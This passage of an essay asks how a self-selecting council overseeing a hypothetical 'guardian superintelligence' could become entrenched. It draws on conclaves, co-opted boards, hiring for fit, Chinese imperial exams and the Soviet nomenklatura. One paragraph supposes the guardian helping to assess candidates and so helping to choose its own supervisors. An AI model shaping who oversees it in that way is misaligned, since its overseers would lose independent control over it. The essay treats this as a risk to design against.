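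Electors may also use a vacancy to seek something the last pope did not give them, such as a greater say. Before the 2025 conclave, the cardinals, most of whom Francis had named, asked for closer collaboration with the pope (Arocho Esteves, *Extraordinary consistory signals Pope Leo's push to work with cardinals*, 2026). Leo linked his 2026 meetings to their requests and said the meetings would become annual from 2027 (Aleteia, *León XIV convocó a todos los cardenales a Roma para un consistorio*, 2026).

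In other ways Leo has kept to Francis's course. The Dicastery for Bishops is the Vatican office whose members advise on the choice of most bishops. Francis reshaped it early in his reign, whereas Leo confirmed 30 members in February 2026, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope confirms 30 members of Dicastery for Bishops* (2026). Since almost all cardinals are bishops first, this office influences the choice of future electors years before any pope makes them cardinals. Leo ran it from 2023 until his election.

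### Prevost's place in the network

A pope also influences which cardinals the electors get to know. *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025) maps the ties among 188 cardinals who had served together in Vatican bodies or taken part in one another's consecrations. It scores the eligible electors in three ways. A cardinal has high status if his contacts are themselves well connected, mediating power if he often lies on the shortest path between other cardinals, and the ability to build coalitions if he has many contacts, belongs to a tight-knit group and has links to other groups.

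Prevost ranked first for status, second for mediation and near the top for coalition-building. He had been a cardinal for only about two years, and many bookmakers gave him a chance of about 1 per cent. A newspaper printed an early version of the ranking on the morning of 8 May, hours before the cardinals elected him pope.

That is impressive, but it is one election, and Soda and colleagues call their study descriptive. The final paper used a broader set of ties than the version in the newspaper, and it put Luis Antonio Tagle, who was not elected, first on two of the three measures. McLellan (2026) reports on a book that attributes Prevost's victory to fragile alliances, which suggests that the election could easily have gone another way. With no record of the votes, researchers can't check whether well-connected cardinals attracted support. Antonioni, Re Fiorentin and Valdano (2025), in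 *Complex totopapa*, simulated the voting instead, treating cardinals whose texts were similar as close in their views. Such a simulation can show what would happen if shared views decided the vote, but not whether they did.

The network study is relevant here mainly because popes help create the ties it maps, by appointing the members of Vatican bodies. Francis made Prevost a cardinal and put him in charge of an office where he worked with many other cardinals. Without this, Prevost would have been far less central in the network. Similarly, if the chair of an oversight body assigned members to committees, the assignments could make some members familiar and trusted long before anyone voted on a new chair.

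### Directors who owe their seats to the person they supervise

A company's directors are supposed to supervise its chief executive and dismiss him if he does badly. Shareholders formally elect them, but the chief executive usually approves the list of candidates, and shareholders almost always vote it through.

In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied about 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies over the period 1996 to 2010. They called a director "co-opted" if he or she joined the board after the current chief executive took office. This differs from co-optation by fellow members because the influence belongs to the chief executive, whom the board supervises. On average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

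Chief executives are normally more likely to lose their jobs after their company's shares do badly. This link was almost two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation above average, at about 0.8, and it nearly disappeared on fully co-opted boards. A one standard deviation rise in co-option also went with 7 per cent higher pay for the chief executive, or about $345,000 a year, but pay was no more closely tied to performance. Capital spending was about 3 per cent higher, which could mean that chief executives were expanding their companies for their own benefit, though the increase did not appear in one of the alternative tests.

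Formal independence did not help much. On average, 69 per cent of directors were legally independent, meaning that they did not work for the company or have close ties to it. Once Coles and colleagues took co-option into account, companies with more independent directors were no more likely to dismiss a failing chief executive. Independent directors who had joined under the chief executive were weak monitors, while those who were on the board before he arrived, and so had helped to hire him, monitored him better.

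Co-option and weak supervision might both have some other cause, such as a long-serving chief executive whom everybody trusts. Coles and colleagues therefore compared each company with itself over time and allowed for how long the chief executive had served. They also used new stock exchange rules, proposed in 2002, that required most directors of every listed company to be independent. Companies that fell short added independent directors, which made some boards more co-opted because the new directors joined under the sitting chief executive.

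In this test the effect on pay remained strong, but the effect on dismissals was only marginally significant, and the effect on investment was too weak to distinguish from chance. The measure of dismissal is also rough, since it counts every chief executive who left before age 60 as forced out.

Co-opted boards may also defend themselves against outsiders. In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) found that these boards adopt more rules that make it hard for another company to buy the firm and replace its managers, and that good governance in other respects reduced the harm. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation, because managers who don't fear dismissal can take risks that may fail. That benefit would matter much less in an oversight body whose job is to notice a guardian's mistakes.

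The comparison with overseers is closest if the people who build and maintain the guardian superintelligence have a say in who oversees it. It would also apply if the council relied on the guardian to assess candidates, because the guardian would then be helping to choose its own supervisors. Judging by company boards, a rule that overseers must have no financial ties to the laboratories would not solve this, because who appointed a director mattered more than the director's legal independence.

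### Three ways to fill a seat

Popes and chief executives influence succession without fully controlling it. We can isolate the effect of a succession rule by returning to the council of twelve, which splits seven to five over whether the guardian should keep blocking every rival AI. We assume that vacancies come one at a time, each member is equally likely to leave next, and nobody changes their mind.

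If the majority picks every successor, the five opponents can only lose seats. When every member is equally likely to leave next, the chance that the next vacancy is one of theirs is 5 in 12, so the first of them leaves after 2.4 vacancies on average. The other four take a further 3, 4, 6 and 12 vacancies on average, so the majority holds all twelve seats after about 27. If members leave in order of seniority instead, this takes at most twelve vacancies, because by then every founder has left.

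If each member names an heir who shares his or her view, a seven-to-five split among the founders never changes. This protects the minority but also preserves the disagreement long after its causes have gone.

Now suppose that nobody tries to exclude anyone, and each successor copies the view of a sitting member drawn at random, with the departing member included in the draw. The seven gain a seat if one of the five leaves and the successor copies one of the seven, which has a probability of 5/12 × 7/12, or 35/144. They lose a seat with the same probability, so about half of all vacancies leave the split unchanged.

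Even so, one side eventually takes everything. The split keeps wandering until it reaches twelve to nothing, and after that there is nobody on the losing side left to copy. Because gains and losses are equally likely, the average number of seats the original majority can expect stays at seven. At the end it holds either twelve seats or none, so its chance of winning must be 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The average number of vacancies before one side wins is

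12 × [5 × (1/11 + 1/10 + 1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5) + 7 × (1/8 + 1/9 + 1/10 + 1/11)] ≈ 92.

Each fraction, once multiplied out, is the average number of vacancies for which the council stays at one particular split. Population geneticists use the same calculation, from the Moran model, to work out how long a gene variant takes to spread through a small population by chance.

If overseers serve for 18 years on average, a vacancy occurs about every year and a half, which gives these times:

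| Who decides the successor's view | Final split | Average vacancies | Average years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 12–0 to the original majority | 27 | 41 |
| The departing member | 7–5 | No change | No change |
| A sitting member drawn at random | 12–0 to the original majority (7/12) or minority (5/12) | 92 | 138 |

A council can lose its internal disagreements without anyone plotting it, though this takes more than three times as long as when the majority chooses new members.

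The history of the papacy suggests that successors don't always turn out as their choosers expect. Suppose one appointee in twenty takes the opposite side from whoever chose them. When each member names an heir, these mistakes slowly even out the founders' split. After ten successions in every seat, the original majority would hold about 6.3 seats on average, down from seven. A majority that picks every successor is much harder to dislodge. Once it had filled every seat, it would usually face at most one opponent, and the chance that opponents held half the seats at any given time would be about 1 in 90,000. That estimate assumes the mistakes are independent, but a disaster that the guardian failed to prevent might change many minds at once.

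The majority is most vulnerable at the start, when replacing one of its seven members with someone who turns out to disagree would split the council six to six. Its reason to screen candidates for their views would therefore be strongest in the first few years.

Founders could borrow the cardinals' two-thirds rule. If a board of twelve were split seven to five and one of the five left, a new appointment would need eight of the remaining eleven votes, so the majority would have to find a candidate whom at least one of the other four accepted. But if the majority ever reached eight seats and one of its four opponents then left, it could fill the vacancy alone. The rule protects a minority only while it is large enough to block an appointment, and by 2025 the cardinals whom Francis had not named were too few to block the election of a pope.

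The rule also works for the cardinals partly because they vote in seclusion, up to four times a day, until they choose somebody. The seven overseers, however, could leave the seat empty. If one of the seven had left, they would have six votes against five, too few to pass a motion, but the guardian's standing instruction to block rival AIs would remain in force. They want that instruction kept, so they would have little reason to compromise.

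## Selection by resemblance and selection by examination

A majority that picks every new overseer can fill a council with people like itself, and the work of the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter gives a reason to expect this even from honest selectors who don't want it. In *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), she studied a large company she called Indsco, which had recently begun to let women into management, and described how its managers tended to promote men who were socially like themselves. She called this homosocial reproduction.

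Kanter attributed the preference for similar people to uncertainty. A company can count the invoices a clerk processes, but nobody can say exactly how well a senior manager handled a year of unforeseen problems. The people who appoint him have to rely on his discretion, and they find it easiest to trust somebody who shares their background and assumptions. If she was right, the preference should be strongest where performance is hardest to measure.

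It would be very hard to measure how well overseers of a guardian superintelligence did their job, because success would mean that nothing happened. Suppose a careful council has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of letting through a disaster it should have prevented, and a careless council has twice that chance. After 18 years, about 98 per cent of careful councils would have a clean record, as would about 96 per cent of careless ones. Overseers would also hear one another argue, which is better evidence than the record. But they would have to judge those arguments by their own idea of good reasoning, so they might overrate like-minded candidates.

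### Hiring for "cultural fit"

In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) shows how this works in graduate hiring at elite investment banks, law firms and management consultancies. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed 120 people involved in that hiring. She also spent nine months in one firm's recruiting department, where she heard its committee discuss candidates.

The firms told interviewers to assess "fit", which in practice meant similarity to current employees in leisure pursuits, background and manner. Interviewers rated skill with clients separately. About four-fifths of interviewers asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. One manager argued against a candidate who had done well on a business problem because his taste for eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film made him "too intellectual" for the firm, and the candidate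 was not invited back.

Rivera asked her interviewees to rank the criteria they used in job interviews. The share who ranked fit first varied with how much the interviews tested other qualities.

| Industry | What the interview contained | Ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Informal conversation | 30 of 40 |
| Investment banking | Conversation and basic questions about finance | 26 of 40 |
| Consulting | Conversation and a business problem lasting 20 to 30 minutes | 16 of 40 |

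New consultants do the most teamwork and new lawyers the least, so the social demands of the job cannot explain this order. The comparison covers only three industries, which also differ in other ways, but the pattern is what Kanter's account would predict. Interviewers who had evidence of skill relied less on resemblance, but they still used it. Once a consulting candidate had shown basic competence, fit often decided the outcome, and one banker admitted to skipping the numerical questions with candidates he liked to avoid seeing them flounder.

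Interviewers' own backgrounds also shaped what they counted as ability. Those who had earned high grades thought grades were important, while those who had not tended to discount them. Former athletes valued varsity sport above other activities. The head of recruiting at one bank told Rivera, "You are basically hiring yourself. This is not an objective process."

Rivera did not sit in on the interviews or measure how well the people hired went on to perform, so her study can't show that choosing for fit produced worse employees. Her interviewees also thought their work needed little specialized knowledge, and overseers would not say that of theirs. The interviewees were hiring juniors, whereas overseers would be choosing equals, and Rivera notes that people might care more or less about similarity in that case. But her interviewees wanted congenial colleagues because they spent long hours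 together, and that reason would apply strongly to twelve overseers who expected to work together for decades.

### Which kinds of resemblance matter

Kanter's managers favoured other men, but later evidence shows that people do not always favour their own sex or race. According to Huffcutt's 2011 review, which Rivera cites, interviewers who share a candidate's sex or race sometimes rate the candidate higher, sometimes lower, and sometimes no differently. At the firm Rivera observed, women and members of ethnic minorities were more likely to get an offer than white and male applicants, although most interviewers were white or male.

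There is better evidence that selectors favor people who resemble them in experience and outlook. The sociologist Michèle Lamont found that scholars awarding prestigious fellowships were more likely to recommend proposals close to their own research interests. These scholars are a closer comparison for overseers than a law firm is, because overseers would also be experts judging other experts.

An oversight body could look diverse even if its members think alike about what could go wrong. Its twelve members might come from twelve countries but have all trained at the same two laboratories, where they learned to worry about the same failures. The founders would not prevent this by requiring a balance of nationality and sex.

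Similarity can also help an unusual candidate if somebody unusual already has a vote. One banker, who considered himself untypical of his firm, told Rivera that he had fought for a shy applicant because he supported people who did not fit the mold. The applicant got the job. The five dissenters on a divided council would be in the banker's position, but a majority that could fill seats without their votes would not need to listen to them.

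### China's examinations

If informal judgement favours resemblance, the obvious remedy is a test. China's imperial government ran the longest trial of this idea. In 622 it opened its civil service examinations to most men, having previously limited them to nominees of senior officials, and it did not abolish them until 1905.

The Song dynasty (960–1279) adopted most of the safeguards that a modern examiner would want. Candidates sat a series of examinations that began in their own prefecture and ended at court. Clerks covered the names on the papers and copied out every answer so that examiners could not recognize a candidate's handwriting. The Song also banned the earlier practice of circulating poems and essays in the capital to impress the examiners. As competition grew, the share of candidates who passed the prefectural stage fell from about half in 1009 to about one in 200 in 1275.

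Anonymous marking could not remove differences in schooling. In 1397 all 51 men who passed the palace examination came from the richer south. The first Ming emperor executed several high officials, read the papers himself and chose another 61 men, all northerners. Later governments set regional quotas.

### Ho, Hymes and the missing relatives

Historians have argued for decades about how many outsiders got in through the examinations. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), Ping-ti Ho used official lists that named the direct male ancestors of each jinshi, or holder of the highest degree. Ho concluded that about half of Ming jinshi came from families without earlier success. A larger set of lists, covering 15,528 men, gives 56 per cent.

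In 1986 Robert Hymes objected that Ho's method would count a man as new if his father and grandfather were undistinguished, even if he had a successful uncle or had married into a powerful family.

Campbell, Xue and Wei, in *Kin Networks and Exam Degree Attainment in 19th Century China*, tested the objection with the records of 34,313 degree holders and 950,927 of their relatives. Many of the men who would have counted as new under Ho's method had other senior relatives with degrees. Frog in Well's *Passing the Exams* (2025), a blog post on the study, reports that only 28.4 per cent of jinshi listed no relatives with degrees, while 32.9 per cent listed ten or more. Men with lower degrees had far fewer relatives with degrees.

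These figures support Hymes, but they overstate his case a little. Degree holders in the database have nearly 28 recorded relatives on average, and the more relatives a historian counts, the more likely one of them is to have a degree, whether or not that relative ever helped. Men with lower degrees also reported fewer relatives in general, so some of the contrast between them and the jinshi may come from record-keeping.

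A deeper problem with lists of successful candidates is that they leave out everyone who failed. If established families made up 2 per cent of the population and supplied half the jinshi, Ho could truthfully report that half of all jinshi were newcomers. Yet a son of an established family would have 49 times an outsider's chance of becoming one. A council that filled half its seats with newcomers could be just as unequal.

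### Following families for six centuries

Genealogies avoid this problem because they include men who never passed an examination. In *Social Mobility in the Long Run*, Shiue (2025) followed seven clans in Tongcheng, a county near the Yangzi River, from about 1300 to 1900, using almost 9,000 father-son pairs. One in three sons of jinshi stayed in the top 2 per cent of society, compared with the one in fifty expected if fathers had made no difference. About 7 per cent of jinshi fathers had sons who also became jinshi, but that figure rests on very few cases, because only some 20 of the 9,800 men in the sample (about 0.2 per cent) held the degree.

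Shiue also found that mobility increased. For most of the period before the mid-seventeenth century, a son kept a large part of his father's advantage or disadvantage. On a scale where 0 means that a son inherited none of it and 1 means that he inherited all of it, her estimate fell from 0.7 to 0.4 over several centuries. The timing roughly fits policies of the Qing dynasty, which took power in 1644. Shiue does not claim that seven clans in one county represent all of China.

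Luo (2022) argues in *Faking Meritocracy in China* that comparing fathers with sons misses most of the inheritance of status. In this account, each family has an underlying standing, made up of wealth, connections and knowledge of how to prepare for the examinations, which any one man's career reflects only imperfectly. A talented family may have an unlucky son, and its grandsons may then recover. Luo estimates that 0.79 of this underlying standing passes to the next generation, although the correlation between a father's status and his son's is only 0.3 to 0.5.

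The difference grows with each generation. If the correlation between father and son is 0.4 and nothing else matters, the correlation between grandfather and grandson should be 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If underlying standing passes on at a rate of 0.79, that correlation should be 0.4 × 0.79, or about 0.32. Luo found that the simpler method predicted correlations 45 per cent below the actual ones across three generations and 62 per cent below across four.

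Luo's data cover elite families in eighteen provinces, so they are good evidence that such families lasted but poor evidence of how often commoners rose. Shiue also objects that some studies finding very slow change link generations by surname, and so may partly measure differences between whole groups. Her own estimate of mobility rose when she allowed for differences between clans. But the lasting standing of a group matters for an oversight body, because individual overseers could come and go while one laboratory kept supplying them.

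Examinations that hid every candidate's name still favoured some families, partly because schooling was expensive. Luo puts elementary schooling at 1.4 to 3 taels of silver a year, when an average nineteenth-century household had about 3 taels left after living costs. According to Hong, Paik and Yun's summary of Jiang and Kung (2020), candidates whose fathers, grandfathers and great-grandfathers had passed were also more likely to pass themselves. Jiang and Kung attribute this largely to cultural capital, roughly the knowledge and habits that a learned family hands down, which money could not easily buy.

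Other evidence shows the examinations weakening an older elite. *Social mobility in the Tang Dynasty as the Imperial Examination rose*, by Wen, Wang and Hout, uses 3,640 tomb epitaphs to study careers between 618 and 907. It compares the effects of passing the examination, belonging to an aristocratic line and having powerful immediate ancestors (Broadstreet, *Quantifying the Rise of Meritocracy*). Aristocratic descent became less important as the examination became more so. Zhang (2023) found that the system also helped sons rise above their fathers' position between 1400 and 1580. Even among chief ministers, the share who placed at least one son in office fell from about 49 per cent before 1200 to about 6 per cent after the sixteenth century, though gaps in the records may account for some of the fall.

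### The French grandes écoles

France has a modern version of selection by examination. Its grandes écoles are small, selective colleges, and the best known admit most students by competitive examination after two years of preparatory classes. In 1945 the state founded the École nationale d'administration (ENA) to recruit senior officials through a single national competition and train them. Four French presidents graduated from it.

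The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued in *The State Nobility* (1989) that these schools made the advantages of a privileged upbringing look like purely personal merit. Children of professionals, senior managers and teachers have long been heavily over-represented in them, even though the exam papers are anonymous. As in China, this can happen without the examiners favouring anyone.

Emmanuel Macron, a graduate of ENA, replaced the school in January 2022 with the Institut national du service public. The reform aimed to widen recruitment and to stop the highest-ranked graduates from going straight into the most prestigious state bodies. Those placements came after the examination, and a ranking earned in a person's twenties could shape a whole career.

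### Ability, openness and independence

Supporters of examinations often assume that exams select able people, admit outsiders and keep those admitted independent. The evidence differs considerably from one claim to the next.

The Chinese examinations selected people who could write well about the Confucian classics. From the Ming dynasty on, candidates had to use a rigid format called the eight-legged essay, which had little to do with running a province. Governments may have benefited from this narrowness, because a poor candidate has a better chance on a test of rote learning than on one covering subjects that only rich families can teach. Choosing the most capable people can therefore conflict with giving everyone an equal chance.

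A test can be much closer to the job than that, as the consultants' business problems were. But to know whether it selects able people, examiners must compare candidates' scores with how well they later do the work. This would be hard to do because overseers' performance is hard to measure. In Kanter's account, the same difficulty leads selectors to trust people like themselves, which is the kind of judgement the test is meant to replace.

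The case that examinations open an elite to outsiders is stronger. China's examinations helped to end the dominance of a hereditary aristocracy and brought in many men whose fathers had not passed, while Venice's Great Council admitted hardly any outsiders after 1323. But the examinations did not give outsiders an equal chance, and families that had learned how to pass kept much of their advantage.

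There is little support for the idea that the examinations made officials independent of the ruler. By enlarging the pool of men who could hold office, they made each official easier to replace. According to selectorate theory, this makes supporters more loyal to the ruler and lets him keep them with smaller rewards. Luo argues that elite families accepted the system because it presented their position as earned, while the state gained officials whose status depended on serving it. From the fourteenth century the government also required one orthodox interpretation of the classics, and the curriculum increasingly stressed loyalty to the emperor. Korea's Joseon dynasty (1392–1897) also recruited officials by examination, and those who passed formed the ruling class, according to Hong and colleagues.

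### A test written by sitting overseers

China's emperors had a reason to keep the examinations fair, because the great families were their rivals. If sitting overseers wrote the entrance test for their own council, the examiners would be the established group, as if the great families had run China's examinations.

Overseers who set an examination could bias it without cheating. Suppose most of them believe that the guardian must block every rival AI, and they include a question on the dangers of licensing independent systems. They would probably give higher marks to candidates who saw the same dangers they did, and regard the others as naive. Such questions would seem to test competence, and the examiners might sincerely think they did.

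A small bias in an examination matters more when fewer candidates pass. For example, two groups of candidates might be equal in size and ability, with scores that would follow the same bell curve on a fair examination. If the questions happen to suit the group trained by the council's own staff and raise its scores by 0.3 of a standard deviation, that group makes up 56 per cent of successful candidates when half of all candidates pass, and 69 per cent when one in a hundred passes.

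Hiding names would help less than it did in China. With only a few hundred qualified people in the world, examiners might recognize candidates from arguments they had made before. An exam on the guardian's inner workings would also favour people the council had already given access. Successful candidates would teach the next ones, so a few research groups could take the place of the learned families, even without kinship.

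An outside body could write and mark the test instead. The overseers would then owe their selection to that body, which might have its own biases, but these would not be the council's. The body could also set problems with checkable answers, such as finding faults planted in smaller AI systems. This would reduce the uncertainty that leads selectors to choose people who resemble them. Nobody knows whether skill at finding such faults would carry over to a superintelligence, and the test would not measure a candidate's judgement about how closely the guardian should watch people.

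Even a fair test would restrain the majority very little if the council could choose anyone who passed. Suppose ten candidates pass and each independently has an even chance of sharing the majority's view. The chance that none of them does is 1 in 1,024, so the majority could almost always find a qualified ally. Giving the seat to the highest scorer, or drawing lots among those who passed, would remove that choice.

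## From custodians to a privileged class, with the Soviet nomenklatura as the case

The fifth premise holds that the overseers' interests diverge from the public's, so even if like-minded people who choose their own successors governed in everyone's interest, this would not last. Soviet Communist Party rule was a long test of something like this premise. The party claimed to hold power on behalf of the workers, and Lenin taught that the state would wither away once classes had disappeared. The party was supposed to be a temporary custodian, like Goertzel's AI nanny, but it ruled for 74 years and its officials became a privileged group.

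### A list of posts

Party committees at each level kept a list, called a nomenklatura, of the posts that nobody could fill without their approval. The word came to mean the people who held those posts. The best-known account is *Nomenklatura*, published in West Germany in 1980 by Michael Voslensky, a Soviet historian who had moved there in 1972.

According to that summary, the CIA's *Review/Summary of Nomenklatura by Michael Voslensky* (1984), ministers and ambassadors were on the list of the Politburo, the small committee that governed the country. Deputy ministers and directors of institutes were on the list of the Secretariat, which ran the party's staff. Only the body that had appointed an official could dismiss him, and it hardly ever did. Political reliability counted for more than skill. Voslensky imagined an Albert Einstein outside the party losing a scientific post to a party member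 called Ivan Stupidov.

Voslensky estimated that about 750,000 people held nomenklatura posts. Around 100,000 led the party, its youth league, the trade unions and similar bodies, and 150,000 ran the state administration. The rest managed the economy, science and education. With their families they came to about three million people, which he put at 1.5 per cent of the population. According to Weeks, other scholars generally agree that the nomenklatura exceeded 500,000. The party made up about 7 per cent of the population, so most of its members did not belong to the nomenklatura.

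The system also protected the people at the top. The party's leaders approved the regional secretaries, who influenced which delegates went to the party congress. The congress elected the Central Committee, a body of a few hundred, which elected the leaders. The historian Robert Daniels called this a circular flow of power. A Soviet leader who promoted regional secretaries was choosing people who could keep him in office, whereas a pope who appoints cardinals influences only the choice of his successor.

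### How trustees acquired interests of their own

The party tried early on to stop its officials from growing rich. From 1920, a communist in an executive post could not earn more than a highly skilled worker and had to give the party part of any outside income. Officials got round the limit with benefits in kind, and in February 1932 the Politburo secretly abolished it.

By Voslensky's time, officials received much of their reward outside their salaries. Senior staff got three coupons a day for the Kremlin canteen, where one portion could feed a family, and many exchanged the coupons for baskets of food that ordinary Moscow shops did not stock. Officials also had special shops, better medical care and free holidays twice as long as a worker's. The rules forbade bribes, but officials often took them, and punishment was rare and mild because their colleagues wanted to take bribes too.

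Most of these benefits came with the post, so an official who lost his job lost them too. That gave him a strong reason to be loyal, much as selectorate theory predicts for supporters whom a leader can easily replace. He could also pass the benefits on to his children only by getting them posts as well. Voslensky found that most of the first generation came from peasant families, but that by the 1970s officials increasingly secured places for their sons and daughters.

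Milovan Djilas, one of the most powerful communists in Yugoslavia until the party expelled him from its leadership in 1954, had explained this development in *The New Class* (1957). He defined ownership as the ability to use, enjoy and dispose of something. Legally, the people owned the factories and the land, but party officials did all three, so in effect they were the owners. In his account, earlier ruling classes had grown rich before they took power, while this one formed afterwards, out of revolutionaries who had wanted to abolish classes. His explanation therefore did not depend on the founders being greedy.

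In *Is there a Ruling Class in the U.S.S.R.?*, the economist Alec Nove accepted that a dominant group existed but suggested that it might be something new in kind, which neither Marx's concepts nor those of Western sociology could describe without large changes. The fifth premise does not depend on what the group is called, but it does require evidence that the group acted in its own interest. Voslensky's main argument was that the class must have been setting policy, because policy stayed much the same under leaders as different as Stalin, Khrushchev, Brezhnev and Andropov. This argument is weak because policy can also persist through habit, or because circumstances leave little choice. The way officials treated a rule that threatened their own jobs is more revealing.

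### Khrushchev's quota

In 1961 Nikita Khrushchev introduced a rule that required the party to replace at least a quarter of the Central Committee and of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, at every regular election. Presidium members could normally serve no more than three terms in a row. The party congress that adopted the rule also dropped about half of the Central Committee's full members.

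Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and the next congress, in 1966, abolished the quotas. It re-elected about four-fifths of the Central Committee's full members, and re-election rates stayed at roughly that level for the rest of Leonid Brezhnev's rule. The slogan for this policy was "stability of cadres". In 1970 the political scientist T. H. Rigby asked in the title of an article whether the leadership was becoming a "self-stabilizing oligarchy".

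The leaders then grew old in office. The Politburo's average age rose from below 60 in 1966 to about 70 by 1981. Brezhnev died in November 1982, aged 75. His successor, Yuri Andropov, died fifteen months later at 69, and Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died thirteen months after that at 73.

The officials who abolished the quota were the people it would have removed, which is the best evidence here that their interests shaped the rules. They also had a respectable argument. Khrushchev had repeatedly reorganized the party and the ministries, and even an official indifferent to his own career might have believed that the country needed experienced people to stay in their jobs. An overseer could make the same argument against term limits.

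### The argument that terror prevented entrenchment

Stalin's officials had no such security. Khrushchev told the party in 1956 that the authorities had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidate members elected to the Central Committee in 1934, most of them in 1937 and 1938. Police records list more than 680,000 executions in those two years, and most of the victims had never held high office. In *The Prophet Outcast* (1963), the historian Isaac Deutscher argued that the purges kept Soviet managers from consolidating as a social group, because none of them stayed in place long enough. If he was right, a ruling group does not inevitably become entrenched, but the Soviet Union prevented this only for a time, and only by mass murder.

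The purges concentrated entrenched power in Stalin, who kept it until he died in 1953. They also made it possible for a later generation of officials to stay in office for decades, because thousands of senior jobs fell vacant at once and young men filled them. Alexei Kosygin became a government minister in 1939 at 34, Dmitry Ustinov took charge of armaments in 1941 at 32, and Andrei Gromyko joined the foreign service in 1939 at 29. All three were still in high office forty years later. Officials promoted together when young will grow old in office together if nobody removes them, and people who had seen their predecessors shot had good reason to want secure jobs. Voslensky similarly traced the ruling class to Stalin, because the surviving Leninists had died in the purges and Stalin's appointees took their places.

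### The officials who outlasted the party

Many party officials stayed in power after the Communist Party lost control and the Soviet Union ended in 1991. In *Long Soviet shadows*, Snegovaya and Petrov (2022) traced the careers and families of the Russian elite under Vladimir Putin. They found that about 60 per cent had nomenklatura origins, although the nomenklatura had made up only 1 to 3 per cent of the Soviet population.

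This figure rests on a broad definition. Snegovaya and Petrov explained in The Insider, a Russian news site, that they counted anyone who was climbing the nomenklatura's career ladder when the Soviet Union collapsed, and anyone whose parents had belonged to it. An ambitious 35-year-old administrator in 1991 would almost certainly have been on that ladder, since there was hardly any other way to advance. The share fell only slightly between 2010 and 2020. An article in The Moscow Times (2025) objected that most of the people counted were the children of minor officials such as factory directors, which makes it doubtful that a hereditary aristocracy rules Russia. Snegovaya and Petrov had themselves found that most of the ties were to the middle and lower ranks.

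So the figure is weak evidence for a closed caste, and comparing it with the share of managers' children in other countries' elites would make it more informative. It is better evidence that people can keep an advantage after the purpose that justified it has gone. Snegovaya argues in *Why Russia's Democracy Never Began* that the old elites also took the most lucrative assets during privatization. Former custodians of public property became its private owners, which fits Djilas's view that they had controlled it all along.

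### Rules, allies and budgets in ordinary agencies

Organizations drift from their purposes even in countries with elections and a free press, so overseers might do so without the censorship and secret police that the Soviet party had. Michels saw this in officials whose livelihoods depended on their party, and later sociologists found other causes of goal displacement.

In 1940 Robert Merton described how staff who are trained to follow rules because the rules serve their organization's purpose can come to value the rules for themselves. His example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot of Admiral Byrd's Antarctic expedition. American officials refused Balchen citizenship, to nobody's benefit, because he had not lived in the United States for five unbroken years. He had been away on an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag.

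Philip Selznick found a different route in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted development in a poor region of the American South. The agency prided itself on working through local people. To win their support, it let the agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers run its farm programme. These groups then changed the agency. It sided with them against other federal bodies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and gave up a policy of keeping broad strips of land around its reservoirs in public hands. Its leaders could defend each concession as necessary for the agency to do anything at all.

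In 1971, William Niskanen suggested that officials want the largest budget they can get, because pay, status and ease of management tend to rise with it. Suppose a legislature values Q inspection teams at 10Q − Q²/2, so that each extra team is worth less than the last, and each team costs 6. The legislature does best with four teams, which are worth 32 and cost 24. A bureau that knows these figures can offer eight teams or none. Eight teams are worth 48 and cost 48, so a legislature that believes these are its only options has no reason to refuse. It then gets twice as many teams as it should want, with no net benefit.

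The theory did poorly when tested. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap reported in 1989 that American federal officials gained little in salary when their agencies grew. André Blais and Stéphane Dion reviewed the evidence in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) and concluded that officials do usually ask for more money, but that bigger budgets are only weakly linked to their personal rewards. Niskanen himself came to think that officials want discretionary money, the part of a budget left over after the work is done. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of their budgets, and would gladly give up large routine operations to work in a small, prestigious unit close to power.

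Dunleavy's version seems more relevant to overseers. A council whose guardian did the work of a large staff would have little reason to want a bigger payroll. Its members would already have the small, prestigious unit, and they would want to keep interesting decisions for themselves.

### How often agencies die

An organization that has lost its purpose does less harm if somebody closes it. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies in his 1923 sample still existed in 1973, a loss of about 0.3 per cent a year.

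Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's method missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than others. Lewis listed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by 1997. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, puts that share at 59 per cent, although Lewis gives 62. Over the 6,550 agency-years in his data, the death rate was about 3.8 per cent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's.

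The two results conflict less than they seem to. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name, place in government and functions all changed, even when its staff and part of its work moved elsewhere. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and created a new board to do its remaining work. Governments often close an organization but seldom give up its functions. This distinction matters for an oversight body because the public might want to keep the function and replace the people.

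Lewis also found that an agency was about two-thirds more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by presidential order, and agencies designed to be temporary faced nearly four times the risk of others. Poor performance may matter less than politics. Among British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, missing performance targets did not raise the risk of closure, but ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had set up.

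The common belief that agencies become less likely to be closed as they age also lacks support. Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians close an agency only after learning how it behaves, so the risk of closure should rise before it falls.

All of this depends on an agency's political opponents winning power over it. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, a later study by Lewis, found that agencies Congress had insulated from presidential control lasted longer. A council that chose its own members would be far more insulated than any of these. No election could bring its opponents to power, so the main reason agencies ended in Lewis's data would not apply.

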